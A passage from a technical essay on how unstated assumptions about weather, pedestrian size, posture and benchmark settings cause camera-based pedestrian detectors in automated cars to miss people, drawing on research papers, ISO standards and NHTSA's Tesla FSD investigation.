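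D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a structural mismatch, in which the training data favour the wrong feature. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. Because the marks reflected the doctors' judgement, a network that did not use them would have scored worse on that data, so every network trained in the same way should show the same defect. With underspecification, a network with suitable features may score just as well as the others, and chance determines whether the pipeline returns it.

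D'Amour and colleagues took complete training pipelines of the kind used in products and varied only choices that should not matter, such as the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the network's random starting values. The resulting models performed equally well on ordinary test data. The researchers then ran stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary tests do not cover. One type measures performance on deliberately shifted data, such as images with added noise or images from a different instrument. The models' results diverged, although all the models should have lost about the same amount of accuracy if the shift had simply made the task harder. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of underspecification in every application they examined, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

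None of those applications was pedestrian detection for cars, so they don't show how large the effect is there. Still, if a developer retrains a detector and its score in clear air stays the same, its behaviour in fog may have changed, so a fog test of the old version no longer counts as evidence about the new one. Abrecht and colleagues likewise point out that two networks with equal performance on their loss functions can have completely different weaknesses.

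*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) addresses the problem by training further models under additional constraints. The more models that can be found this way, the further the data are from determining a single solution. The search can also uncover useful features that standard training misses. The paper concludes that minimising average training error cannot guarantee performance on data from a different distribution, so developers have to supply more information about the task.

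Listing fog in the ODD has no effect on the network until somebody turns the entry into images, a training constraint or a test. Findings by D'Amour and colleagues suggest that steering a pipeline towards better features does not have to reduce its ordinary test performance.

### Detectors tested on unfamiliar data sets

Researchers can look for the effects of an incomplete context by training a detector on one data set and testing it on another, recorded elsewhere by different people. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) did this with the leading pedestrian detectors of the time. The detectors performed well on test images from the data set they were trained on, but poorly on images from other data sets. A general-purpose object detector not adapted to pedestrians generalised much better. The paper suggests that specialised designs may have become biased towards popular benchmarks,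 for example through their anchor settings. Anchors are the preset box sizes and shapes that many detectors use as starting points when locating objects. Choosing a box shape to suit one data set builds in an assumption about the environment, in a place where engineers would not normally look for one.

A follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), compared five pedestrian detectors and a general baseline on two collections of street images, CityPersons and Caltech. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector, did worse across data sets when it was tailored to pedestrians. The tailored and plain versions have the same basic design, so the tailoring is the likely reason. The follow-up also rules out a training set that is too small or has too few crowds as the cause of the poor results, because CityPersons is more diverse and dense than Caltech.

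Both papers are several years old, so their rankings should not be applied to current detectors. Comparisons between data sets also have a more lasting limitation, because the data sets differ in many ways at once, including the camera, the streets and the rules for drawing boxes. A drop in performance therefore shows that the detector depends on something in its original data, but not what that is. To isolate the effect of fog, a tester would need the same scenes with and without it. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of test a contrastive evaluation, in which the tester modifies a single input in a defined way and checks whether the output changes when it should not. Even then, a network may respond differently to artificial fog than to real fog.

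### Does broader training data close the gap?

The 2020 paper also found that diverse, crowded images from the web are an efficient source for pretraining, the initial training a network receives before developers adapt it to its task. It proposed training the detector progressively and reported that this worked well for pedestrian detection in driving. Open-vocabulary detectors extend the idea by learning from large collections of images and text. They can search for an object named in words, so a developer could enter "firefighter" without first collecting labelled images of firefighters.

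There is a good argument that such data help. A large web collection probably contains fog, scooters and unusual clothing that an ODD mistakenly omits. In D'Amour's terms, each new kind of image can also rule out some of the models that fitted the old data equally well. For example, a network that relied on shadows would do badly on a collection with many overcast scenes, so training would move it towards other features.

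For the assurance case, however, training on web images makes gaps in the data harder to identify. A reviewer can establish that a small, planned data set contains no fog, but may not be able to find out how many of a billion web images show a pedestrian in fog from the height of a windscreen. Images of people almost hidden by glare are probably scarce, because photographers tend to photograph things they can see. If the collection includes images from the public test set, this leakage will make the detector look better than it is. Even if the detector accepts any word, someone still has to choose which words to give it.

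Broad pretraining may well prevent more misses than another month of planned recordings, but the size of the pretraining collection is weak evidence of how well the detector works in any particular condition. The developer still has to name the condition, collect suitable images from the car's own camera and measure the detector's performance on them.

### Tesla's software in fog, glare and dust

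The official investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) shows how difficult it can be to trace a real failure to its source. FSD steers and brakes under the driver's supervision and perceives the road only through cameras. In mid-2021, when Tesla began to move away from using radar alongside cameras, it introduced a "degradation detection system", which is meant to warn the driver when camera visibility is too poor.

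The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024, based on four crash reports. The trade-press article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* states that the investigation followed the death of a pedestrian struck by a Tesla Model Y with FSD engaged. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which could provide the basis for seeking a recall, according to a Bloomberg report in Transport Topics. The upgraded investigation covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA counts nine crashes, one of them fatal, and plans to analyse six more incidents.

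NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, contains statements of different strength:

- **Observations from crashes.** In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.
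- **Concerns.** NHTSA writes that the available data "raise concerns" about a more general failure to detect poor visibility or warn the driver appropriately. It has not yet established that failure as a defect.
- **Tesla's estimate.** Tesla began to develop an update to the system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Its own analysis indicates that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That leaves six for which Tesla does not claim even a possible effect.
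- **Uncertainty about the count.** Tesla described limitations in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes that this could have led to under-reporting, so nobody should calculate a crash rate from the nine cases.

The observations fit the mechanism described above, but they do not prove it. Tesla's developers may have left fog and glare out of their description, or they may have listed both and collected too few images. They may also have had plenty of images, but the camera may be unable to record enough contrast in such conditions. In that case, more data would not help much, but a radar might.

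NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, includes questions that could help separate these explanations. NHTSA asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise, and how far away it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust are in the training, validation and test data for two versions of Tesla's "Vision Failsafe". Because this failsafe is also trained on data, it can have the same blind spot as the detector it backs up.

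The letter still refers to an "Alleged Defect". It calls glare, fog and airborne dust relatively common. It also asks Tesla to confirm or correct several public claims, including Elon Musk's statement that FSD "can operate in all conditions", which he made in reply to a post about its difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believes that statement would think the system has no environmental limits.

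Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about individual crashes and design changes. Answers to the questions about unrecognised conditions and the failsafe's training data were still due on 12 August. At the time of the memo, the investigation was still open and NHTSA had not ordered a recall.

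## What evidence shows that the operating environment is described and covered well enough?

Developers need evidence that they have described the operating environment well enough and that their images match the description. They can use a standard vocabulary and a hazard analysis for the description, and coverage measures and statistical estimates for the images. They can also equip the car to detect unfamiliar conditions as it drives.

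### A standard vocabulary and a hazard analysis

The ODD taxonomy in ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, gives developers a common vocabulary. Its public draft, ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2022), groups operating conditions into three categories. Scenery is everything that does not move, such as lanes, road surfaces and junctions. Environmental conditions include temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles, illumination and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

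A developer can include a condition in the operational design domain (ODD), exclude it, or exclude it only in combination with others. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) contains such an ODD for a camera-based detector. It includes clear, snowy, overcast and partly cloudy weather, but excludes city streets on clear nights if the image's brightness, contrast and clearness match a known bad case.

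Working through the headings makes some omissions less likely, since a heading such as "particulates" can prompt a developer to think about fog, smoke and dust. But the prompts are only as detailed as the vocabulary. The draft's definition of vulnerable road users mentions motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians and people with disabilities or reduced mobility, so a developer reading it may think of wheelchair users but probably not of firefighters in breathing masks.

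In the draft, ISO accepts that no practical ODD definition will cover everything in the "target operational domain", the real conditions where the vehicle will drive. It therefore calls for objective boundaries, such as "visibility below 100 metres" rather than "poor visibility", and for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves its ODD. The draft also requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD, but the published standard covers neither basic test procedures nor requirements for monitoring ODD attributes.

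The vocabulary lists conditions but does not rank them by danger, which a hazard analysis is meant to do. Gauerhof, Munk and Burton propose extending the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 to environmental properties. They also recommend STAMP, a method that looks for inadequate control of a whole system as well as broken parts. Analysts could take each entry in the vocabulary and ask how it might hide a pedestrian from the camera. The answers, such as low sun for "illumination", reflections on a wet road for "surface" and fog for "particulates", are candidate triggering conditions.

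The preliminary version of ISO 21448 already required developers to identify such triggers and assess their effect on safety. Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein (2021), in *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*, note that the triggers can then serve as test scenarios, although the preliminary version does not specify how to carry out the tests.

Recorded data can reveal triggering conditions that the analysts overlooked. In one approach, experts draw a Bayesian network, a diagram of how conditions influence one another and the detector, with probabilities estimated from data. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) builds on this approach with a method that adds a new triggering condition to the model if the data contradict the diagram.

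Engineers can also use the ODD to find gaps in the image data. In *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023), an interview study, one engineer described sorting camera data by the entries in the ODD to see which entries had too few images. Another warned that some missing data are hard to obtain. For example, finding images with animals requires searching existing recordings.

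### From a vehicle goal to data requirements

Gauerhof reprints a study that follows this path from the whole vehicle down to single images. In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) begin with the goal that the car must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. Their ODD includes UK roads in daylight and variable weather. They assume that pedestrians cross only at the crossing, so the study does not cover someone who steps off the pavement elsewhere.

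To meet this goal, the detector must identify every pedestrian on or close to the crossing when the car is 50 metres away from it, and locate each one to within 50 centimetres. It must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image in five. It must also work in all situations within the ODD and tolerate defined component failures.

The 50-metre figure is meant to be the comfortable braking distance of a car that travels at 60 km/h and slows by 20 km/h per second. This appears to be a miscalculation, though on the safe side. The car stops in three seconds, but because it slows steadily, it covers only about 25 metres. It would cover 50 metres in those three seconds if it did not brake at all. The extra 25 metres could still allow for delays in the computer and the brakes.

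The limit of one missed image in five also needs more precise wording. If it applies to any five consecutive images, the detector can never miss two in a row. If it is an average over ten seconds, then at the camera's rate of 30 images per second the detector could miss 60 in a row and lose the pedestrian for two seconds. Gauerhof and colleagues justify the limit by saying that the next component ignores changes in a single image, a reason that supports only the first reading.

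They then write fourteen requirements for the data, grouped under relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. For example, a labelled box must enclose the whole pedestrian, because a box that cuts off an arm could make a detector seem to meet the 50-centimetre limit when it does not. They check the requirements against JAAD, a public collection of videos from 240 hours of driving.

| Property | Requirement | Finding for JAAD |
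|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Crossings of UK types | Recorded in North America and Eastern Europe; no pelican crossings, a signal-controlled UK type |
| Relevant | Pedestrians who may use UK crossings | Children and a man with a buggy, but no people with disabilities, too little variety of skin colour and ethnicity, and no umbrellas or waterproof jackets |
| Relevant | Image format and camera position similar to the car's | Satisfied |
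| Complete | Sufficient range of environmental conditions | Rain and snow, but no fog, sunset or varied positions of the sun |
| Complete | Sufficient range of pedestrians | Various ages, heights and walking speeds, but nobody running |
| Complete | Sufficient range of distances | Most pedestrians very close to the car, few at 50 metres |
| Complete | Sufficient range of partly hidden pedestrians | Some, behind gates or cars |
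| Complete | Effects of component failures | None |
| Accurate | Everyone labelled, with boxes at most 10 per cent too large | Little information on how anyone checked the labels |
| Balanced | Comparable numbers for each relevant class and feature | No control over the numbers in a public data set |

Gauerhof and colleagues conclude that JAAD is not sufficient for their scenario, which did not surprise them. The written requirements were useful because they revealed the gaps before anyone relied on the detector. For example, the ODD includes fog, but none of the videos show it. They suggest partly filling the gaps with computer-generated images or, preferably, making new recordings at UK crossings.

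The table shows a weakness in the method. All five completeness requirements require a "sufficient" range, but none specifies a number. The researchers noticed the missing umbrellas because they thought about the British climate, and another team might not have done so.

They also measured the log-average miss rate of a detector trained on JAAD. This is the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over detection thresholds that allow different numbers of false detections per image. The rate was 29.0 per cent for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. Among fully visible pedestrians, it was 8.0 per cent for those 100 to 200 pixels tall but 46.8 per cent for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. The detector therefore performed worst on distant pedestrians, where the 50-metre requirement matters most. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels from the earlier example, an adult at 50 metres would be only 36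 pixels tall, too small to be included in this test.

Reporting a pass under an ODD label such as "snow" can suggest much broader testing than was done. For the smallest fully visible pedestrians, the miss rate was 39.3 per cent in snow, lower than the 46.8 per cent overall. But the snow was lying on the ground, and none of the videos showed it falling. The whole data set also covers only five locations, and most of the videos come from one of them.

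### Counting combinations

Developers can measure "sufficient range" if they describe each scene by a fixed list of attributes and values. With eight attributes, such as weather, light, road surface and the pedestrian's clothing, and four values for each, there are 4⁸, or 65,536, possible combinations. Even if 10,000 test scenes each had a different combination, they would cover only about 15 per cent of the total.

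Combinatorial testing sets a more modest target. Eight attributes form 28 pairs, and each pair of attributes has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 448 value pairs in total. Every scene contains 28 of them, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can include all 448. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the general measure as

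CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of combinations of t values that occur in the data set D, and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. For pairs, t is 2. If 403 of the 448 value pairs occur, coverage is about 90 per cent. The word "valid" leaves room for judgement, because a developer who wrongly dismisses a combination as impossible makes the denominator smaller and the coverage look better.

Full pairwise coverage can still miss dangerous combinations. For example, low sun reflected from a wet road might hide pedestrians in pale coats. The test set may contain each pair of these conditions but no scene with all three, because pairwise coverage requires only some of the 3,584 value triples in this example. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations could find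 more than 90 per cent of software failures, but adds that a fault may depend on more parameters than the tests combine. It is also unclear whether the 90 per cent figure applies to neural networks, which can react to textures that nobody would list as a parameter.

Coverage also records only whether a combination is present. One image of a child in fog covers that pair but shows almost nothing about how often the detector misses children in fog.

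A related measure, set difference coverage, is the share of combinations in one data set that do not occur in another. If recordings from customers' cars contain 400 value pairs and 60 of them are missing from the training data, the result is 0.15, and the developer knows which 60 pairs to collect. This is more informative than a percentage of all theoretical combinations because it is based on what cars actually encounter.

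Other methods, such as k-projection coverage for perception tests, use expert judgement to reduce the number of combinations, according to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022). *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) instead generates images from text descriptions of the combinations, and optionally uses combinatorial testing to select a subset. The generated images can show scenes that are hard to record, but conditions such as fog still have to look realistic.

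*WM-Cov* (2026), a coverage measure for simulated driving tests, takes a weighted average of the coverage of single values and the coverage of pairs, on the grounds that failures often come from interactions between context and behaviour. This average can hide low coverage of pairs, which is the more important figure. With equal weights, a test set that covers 100 per cent of single values but only 60 per cent of pairs scores 80 per cent, so developers should report the two figures separately.

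### Matching the frequencies on the road

A test set can contain every value pair and still give the wrong miss rate if its proportions differ from those where the system will be used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent on a sample of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent on a sample of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, its accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

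Wiesbrock therefore adds probabilities to the operational design domain (ODD). Developers specify how often each value occurs and how some values depend on others, for example how temperature depends on the season. An algorithm fills in the rest to produce a full probability model, from which testers can draw representative scenes. Wiesbrock's report demonstrates the modelling on automatic train operation.

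This seems to conflict with Gauerhof, Munk and Burton's argument that validation data need not match real frequencies because rare, critical situations require adequate tests, but the two positions are compatible if testers oversample rare conditions and then weight the results. In the earlier fog example, with miss rates of 2 per cent in clear air and 40 per cent in fog, a test set with equal numbers from both conditions gives a miss rate of 21 per cent. Weighting the two results by their real frequencies gives 2.4 per cent, while the large fog sample provides a dependable figure for fog. The weights are only as accurate as the estimate of how often fog occurs, and testers cannot weight a condition that is missing from the model of the operating environment.

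### Estimating the share of unseen scenes

Developers can estimate how often a car will meet a combination of conditions that their sample does not contain. *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) describes the classic Good-Turing estimate. The probability that the next scene shows an unseen combination is about f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of combinations that occur exactly once in the sample and n is the number of sampled scenes. If 300 combinations occur exactly once in 10,000 scenes, the estimate is 3 per cent.

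Any scene in the sample can be treated as the next one the car encounters. It is new only if its combination appears in none of the other 9,999 scenes, which is true of 300 of the 10,000.

The estimate assumes that the scenes are independent random draws from the same distribution as future driving. Images from video are often not independent. A rare combination that stays in view for three seconds at ten images per second appears in 30 images, so it is never counted as a combination seen only once, and the estimate comes out too low. Testers should count separate encounters instead of images. A sample recorded only in summer is little help in estimating unseen combinations in winter. The formula also fails on scenes chosen to cover all value pairs, because they are not a random sample, so developers need different data sets for coverage tests and for this estimate.

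The estimate depends most on the list of attributes, because it can predict new combinations of listed values but cannot reveal an attribute that nobody recorded. If fog is not on the list, a foggy street is recorded as "daylight, city street, adult pedestrian". That combination may occur thousands of times in the sample, so the scene counts as familiar even if no image in the sample shows fog.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows that estimated coverage depends strongly on how finely operating conditions are divided into categories. It measures the blind spot as the total probability of combinations with fewer than a chosen number of examples, because one example is rarely enough to train on. Merging categories can shrink the estimated blind spot but never enlarge it. In recordings from body-worn motion sensors, dividing 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states, using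 the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, enlarged the blind spot each time. With still finer categories, about 95 per cent of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

Those data come from wearables, and a repeat of the analysis used 275 hospital admissions, so neither result applies to roads. Pal and colleagues also used observed frequencies as probabilities, which gives states outside the sample a probability of zero, so the true blind spot may be larger. But almost any data set seems to have poor coverage if the categories are fine enough, so the 3 per cent in the driving example is meaningful only together with the eight attributes it is based on.

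A detector may still find pedestrians in combinations it has not seen. If 3 per cent of pedestrians appear in unseen combinations, and the detector finds 70 per cent of them and 98 per cent of the rest, it finds about 97.2 per cent overall. Unseen combinations would then account for nearly a third of its misses. Developers cannot measure the 70 per cent in advance because, by definition, they have no examples of those combinations.

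### Monitoring conditions while driving

A run-time monitor is software that checks during driving whether conditions still resemble those in which the detector works. If they do not, the car can slow down, hand over to the driver or stop safely. The monitor can fail by missing cases where the detector is unreliable or by raising a false alarm when the detector is working well.

An early example is FACER (2020), short for "feature activation consistency checker". It is a small second network that uses a summary of the detector's internal activity, 2,966 numbers per image, to label each image as normal or anomalous. Developers train it on artificially distorted images and do not have to retrain the detector. Gauerhof and colleagues applied FACER to the pedestrian detector trained on JAAD, after finding that pasting patches of random noise into the images raised the detector's log-average miss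 rate from 29 to 98 per cent.

The researchers measured FACER's performance by AUROC, the probability that an anomalous image receives a higher anomaly score than a normal one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FACER reached 1.00 for images with grey boxes pasted into them and 0.90 for images from Cityscapes, neither of which it had seen in training. It had more difficulty with changes in brightness when it had not been trained on them, probably because normal images vary in brightness too.

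These values do not include a false-alarm or miss rate at any particular threshold, which a car would need. If a monitor caught 90 per cent of anomalies and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of normal images, and one image in a hundred were anomalous, only about one alarm in twelve would indicate a real anomaly. Images from Cityscapes are also unfamiliar but not necessarily difficult, so a monitor that flags them may not flag images in which the detector has missed someone.

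The monitor that Salvi and colleagues published in 2025 is easier to inspect. It learns "if–then" rules that link operating conditions to the detector's errors. Its inputs are the weather, the type of scene, the time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness, contrast and blur. The rules are called "fuzzy" because they allow for degrees of similarity. Training on 6,127 images from the driving data set BDD100K produced ten clusters of conditions, two of which were associated with unreliable detection. Salvi and colleagues excluded these two clusters from the ODD quoted above and tested the monitor on further images within that ODD.

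They report the shares of all images on which each monitor caught an error, missed one or raised a false alarm. Dividing these by the number of images with and without an error gives approximate miss and false-alarm rates:

| Monitor | Detector errors missed | Correct images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy rules | 96% | 2.5% |
| Neural network | 93% | 9.5% |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 61% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 53% | 35% |
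| Random guesses | 49% | 39% |

The percentages are rough, because the share of images with an error should be the same for every monitor but ranges from 40 to 47 per cent, though the overall pattern is clear. The fuzzy monitor causes few interruptions mainly because it hardly ever raises an alarm. Still, at ten images per second, a false-alarm rate of 2.5 per cent would mean a false alarm about every four seconds, unless the software waited for several alarms in a row before responding.

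Most detector errors are harmless, so a second test counted only those that could lead to a collision because the detector missed a stopped car ahead. The fuzzy monitor caught none of these errors. The neural network caught about 85 per cent, but it also flagged 77 per cent of the images without such an error. These results rest on very few cases, because only about half a per cent of the images contained a hazardous miss.

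Salvi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their monitor can improve safety while keeping the detector available, but their figures support only the claim about availability. The researchers say the safety gain was small because the ODD had already excluded the unreliable conditions, leaving little for the monitor to do. However, the detector still missed at least one object in about 41 per cent of the images within that ODD. The rules are more convincing as a way to find and describe bad conditions during development than as protection on the road.

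Experience with cars on the road is also discouraging. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed show that a visibility monitor can miss dangerous conditions, but not how often it does.

More basically, every monitor, including Tesla's failsafe, has its own operating context, which developers can leave incomplete. Salvi and colleagues assume that a separate monitor detects when the car leaves its ODD, but they do not build one. The weather and scene labels in their test came with the data set, but in a moving car some other function would have to supply them, and it could mistake smoke for an overcast sky.

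A monitor can still be useful if it is incomplete. Its task can be much simpler than the detector's, because it only has to detect poor visibility, whatever the cause. It can also use a different sensor, so conditions that impair the camera do not necessarily impair the monitor. An instrument that measures how far light travels through the air would react to smoke even if its designers had considered only fog. FACER gives some support for this argument, because it recognised several kinds of distortion that were absent from its training.

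The strength of the reply depends on whether the monitor and the detector fail independently. Suppose the detector is unreliable for 1 per cent of driving time and the monitor misses 10 per cent of unfamiliar conditions. If the two are independent, the car drives with an unreliable detector and no warning for 0.1 per cent of the time. If the monitor's misses all fall within the periods when the detector is unreliable, the figure could be as high as 1 per cent. A developer who claims the lower figure has to test both on the same difficult scenes, including kinds of scene that neither team used in training.

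## How does an unstated assumption about pedestrians lead to a missed pedestrian?

A developer may describe the roads, light and weather thoroughly and still write a requirement that protects only some pedestrians. The minimum height in pixels in the earlier example protected adults but not children. Unless someone writes down how tall pedestrians must be for such a requirement to work, nobody will check that assumption when the car or the camera changes.

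### From pixels to stopping distance

In another illustrative example, a camera has a focal length f of 1,200 pixels, and the detector is reliable for anyone whose height in the image, h, is at least 35 pixels. Solving the earlier formula, h = f × H / Z, for the distance Z gives the greatest distance at which the detector reliably finds a person of body height H:

Z = f × H / h

This distance is about 58 metres for an adult 1.7 metres tall (1,200 × 1.7 / 35) and about 34 metres for a child 1.0 metre tall.

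The car covers some distance at constant speed v during its reaction time t, then brakes with deceleration a. Its total stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / 2a

With a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs about 33 metres to stop from 50 km/h (13.9 to react and 19.3 to brake) and about 44 metres from 60 km/h (16.7 to react and 27.8 to brake).

| Pedestrian | Detectable from | Distance to spare at 50 km/h | Distance to spare at 60 km/h |
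|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 1.7 m | 58 m | 25 m | 14 m |
| Wheelchair user, 1.3 m | 45 m | 11 m | 0 m |
| Child, 1.0 m | 34 m | 1 m | 10 m too short |

If the car is travelling at 60 km/h before it brakes, it hits the child at about 36 km/h, even though the detector has met its requirement. If it is travelling at 50 km/h, it stops in time, but with only a metre to spare. At that speed, with ten images per second, the car travels 1.4 metres between images, so missing the child in a single image at the wrong moment would use up that margin.

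The developer can find the hidden assumption by reversing the calculation to get the height of the shortest person the requirement protects, H = h × d / f. This height is 0.97 metres at 50 km/h and 1.30 metres at 60 km/h. Using 35 pixels at 60 km/h therefore assumes that every pedestrian is at least 1.3 metres tall. To protect the child at that speed, the detector would have to be reliable from 27 pixels. Even then, the calculation assumes that the child is in view from the start and does not step out from behind a parked van.

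### Minimum heights in benchmarks

Research benchmarks contain similar assumptions. Dollár, Wojek and colleagues introduced the Caltech benchmark, based on street videos from Los Angeles, in 2009 and published a more extensive evaluation, *Pedestrian Detection*, in 2011 (a separate work from the 2022 comparison with the same main title). They used the pixel-height formula to decide which sizes matter for driving, with a focal length of about 1,000 pixels and a pedestrian 1.8 metres tall. At 55 km/h, such a person is 4 seconds away when 30 pixels tall and 1.5 seconds away when 80 pixels tall, so they concluded that detection between these sizes is essential. A child 1.0 metre tall is only 2.2 and 0.8 seconds away at the same sizes.

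Dollár and colleagues' main test setting, which they call "reasonable", includes only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at most 35 per cent hidden. They chose these limits because the detectors of the time did so badly on smaller or more hidden pedestrians. The best log-average miss rate was 51 per cent in the reasonable setting and 83 per cent for all labelled pedestrians.

The limits make sense for ranking detectors, because a test that every detector fails does little to show which is better. But the median pedestrian in the Caltech data is 48 pixels tall, so the height limit alone excludes more than half of the labelled boxes. The scoring software ignores the excluded people, so missing them does not lower a detector's score. With the Caltech camera, the height limit excludes a 1.0-metre child beyond 20 metres and a 1.8-metre adult beyond 36 metres, and a safety engineer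 who uses the score also accepts these distance limits.

### Box shapes and upright posture

The width of a pedestrian's box changes with every step, while the height stays nearly constant. To stop this from affecting the scores, Dollár and colleagues set the width of every box, labelled or detected, to 0.41 times its height, the average ratio in their data.

*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) built the same ratio into its labels. Annotators drew a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, and software turned the line into a box with that ratio. Consistent boxes help training, and the line lets annotators estimate the full extent of someone partly hidden. However, the method works only for upright people.

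Zhang and colleagues sorted the people in CityPersons by posture. Pedestrians who walk, run or stand make up 83 per cent, riders 10 per cent and sitting people 5 per cent. The rest have unusual postures, such as stretching. Sitting people and those in unusual postures have a box around their visible parts but no full-body box, and the scoring software ignores them. The baseline experiments also left them out of training, both as examples of pedestrians and as examples of background. A wheelchair user would presumably count as a sitting person, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user in CityPersons without lowering its score.

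Applying the fixed ratio to wheelchair users would not solve the problem. Suppose a wheelchair user seen from the side is 1.3 metres tall and 1.1 metres long, including the chair. The fixed ratio gives a labelled box only 0.53 metres wide. If the detector outlined the person and the chair perfectly, its box would overlap the label by 48 per cent, just below the usual minimum of 50 per cent. The test would count a correct detection as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm. Gauerhof mentions a fatal case involving another wide outline, in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian pushing a bicycle in 2018.

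The ratio also appears in detector design. For CityPersons, *PedHunter* (2019) uses a single preset box shape, 2.44 times as tall as it is wide, which is 1 divided by 0.41. For CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd scenes, it uses three shapes, with ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. A detector adjusts its preset boxes to fit each object, so it can still find a wide outline, but only with a larger correction.

Preset box sizes can also encode an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that Faster R-CNN with its default settings performed poorly on the small pedestrians in the Caltech data. They replaced its three default box sizes with eleven based on the distribution of pedestrian heights in those data, which reduced the log-average miss rate from 21.0 to 18.1 per cent. The new sizes were sensible for that camera, but a lens with a different focal length would change all the pedestrians' heights in the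 image.

### Crowds, hidden legs and flat ground

A detector usually produces several boxes for the same person. Many detectors apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it too much. This step relies on the assumption that two strongly overlapping boxes show one person. But two people can also produce such boxes. For example, two adults may both be 1.7 metres tall and at nearly the same distance from the camera, and their boxes may have the standard ratio. If the adults' centres are less than 23 centimetres apart sideways, the boxes overlap by more than half. With an overlap limit of half, the software deletes one adult's box.

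A 1.0-metre-tall child directly in front of an adult has a much smaller box that overlaps the adult's by only about 35 per cent, so both boxes remain. But Dollár and colleagues describe a variant of suppression that measures overlap relative to the area of one box alone. The child's box lies entirely inside the adult's, so the overlap is 100 per cent and the software deletes the child's box if it has the lower score. The variant improved benchmark results. The deletion may do no harm while the two stay together, because the car brakes for the adult, but it matters if the child runs ahead.

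Errors of this kind are rare in data with few people. Zhang and colleagues report an average of 1.4 people per training image in Caltech and 7.0 in CityPersons. *PedHunter* gives 22.6 for CrowdHuman.

Another common assumption is that a pedestrian's legs are visible. In the Caltech data, over 70 per cent of pedestrians are partly hidden in at least one image, usually at the lower body, because most obstacles stand on the ground. A wall half a metre high hides 29 per cent of a 1.7-metre adult but 50 per cent of a 1.0-metre child, so the "reasonable" evaluation setting includes the adult but excludes the child.

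On flat ground, pedestrians appear mostly in a narrow horizontal band of a car camera's image, as *WiderPerson* (2019) reports for both the Caltech and CityPersons datasets. Dollár and colleagues suggest that using this pattern could speed up detection considerably but would reduce false positives only moderately.

Assuming that the road is flat can cause a system to miss a pedestrian on a hill. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels is 1.3 metres above a flat road. The feet of a pedestrian 40 metres away then appear 1,200 × 1.3 / 40, or 39 pixels, below the horizon. If the road has risen by 1 metre at that point, they appear only 9 pixels below it. Software that assumes a flat road would place the pedestrian 173 metres away. At that distance, someone who appears 51 pixels tall in the image would be over 7 metres tall, so a plausibility check might discard the correct detection.

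### How often do detectors miss children?

In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 images from four sets of street scenes. Two annotators independently labelled pedestrians as children or adults by their appearance, and an arbitrator helped settle disagreements. Of the 20,115 people with an age label, 591 were children.

On average, the detectors missed 43.9 per cent of the children and 23.8 per cent of the adults, a difference of 20 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set. Average miss rates for men and women differed by only 1.2 points, and those for people with light and dark skin by 0.4 points.

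These figures cover only people at least 50 pixels tall and at most slightly hidden, so the gap exists even among pedestrians who count as reasonable to detect in benchmarks.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Difference | Ratio |
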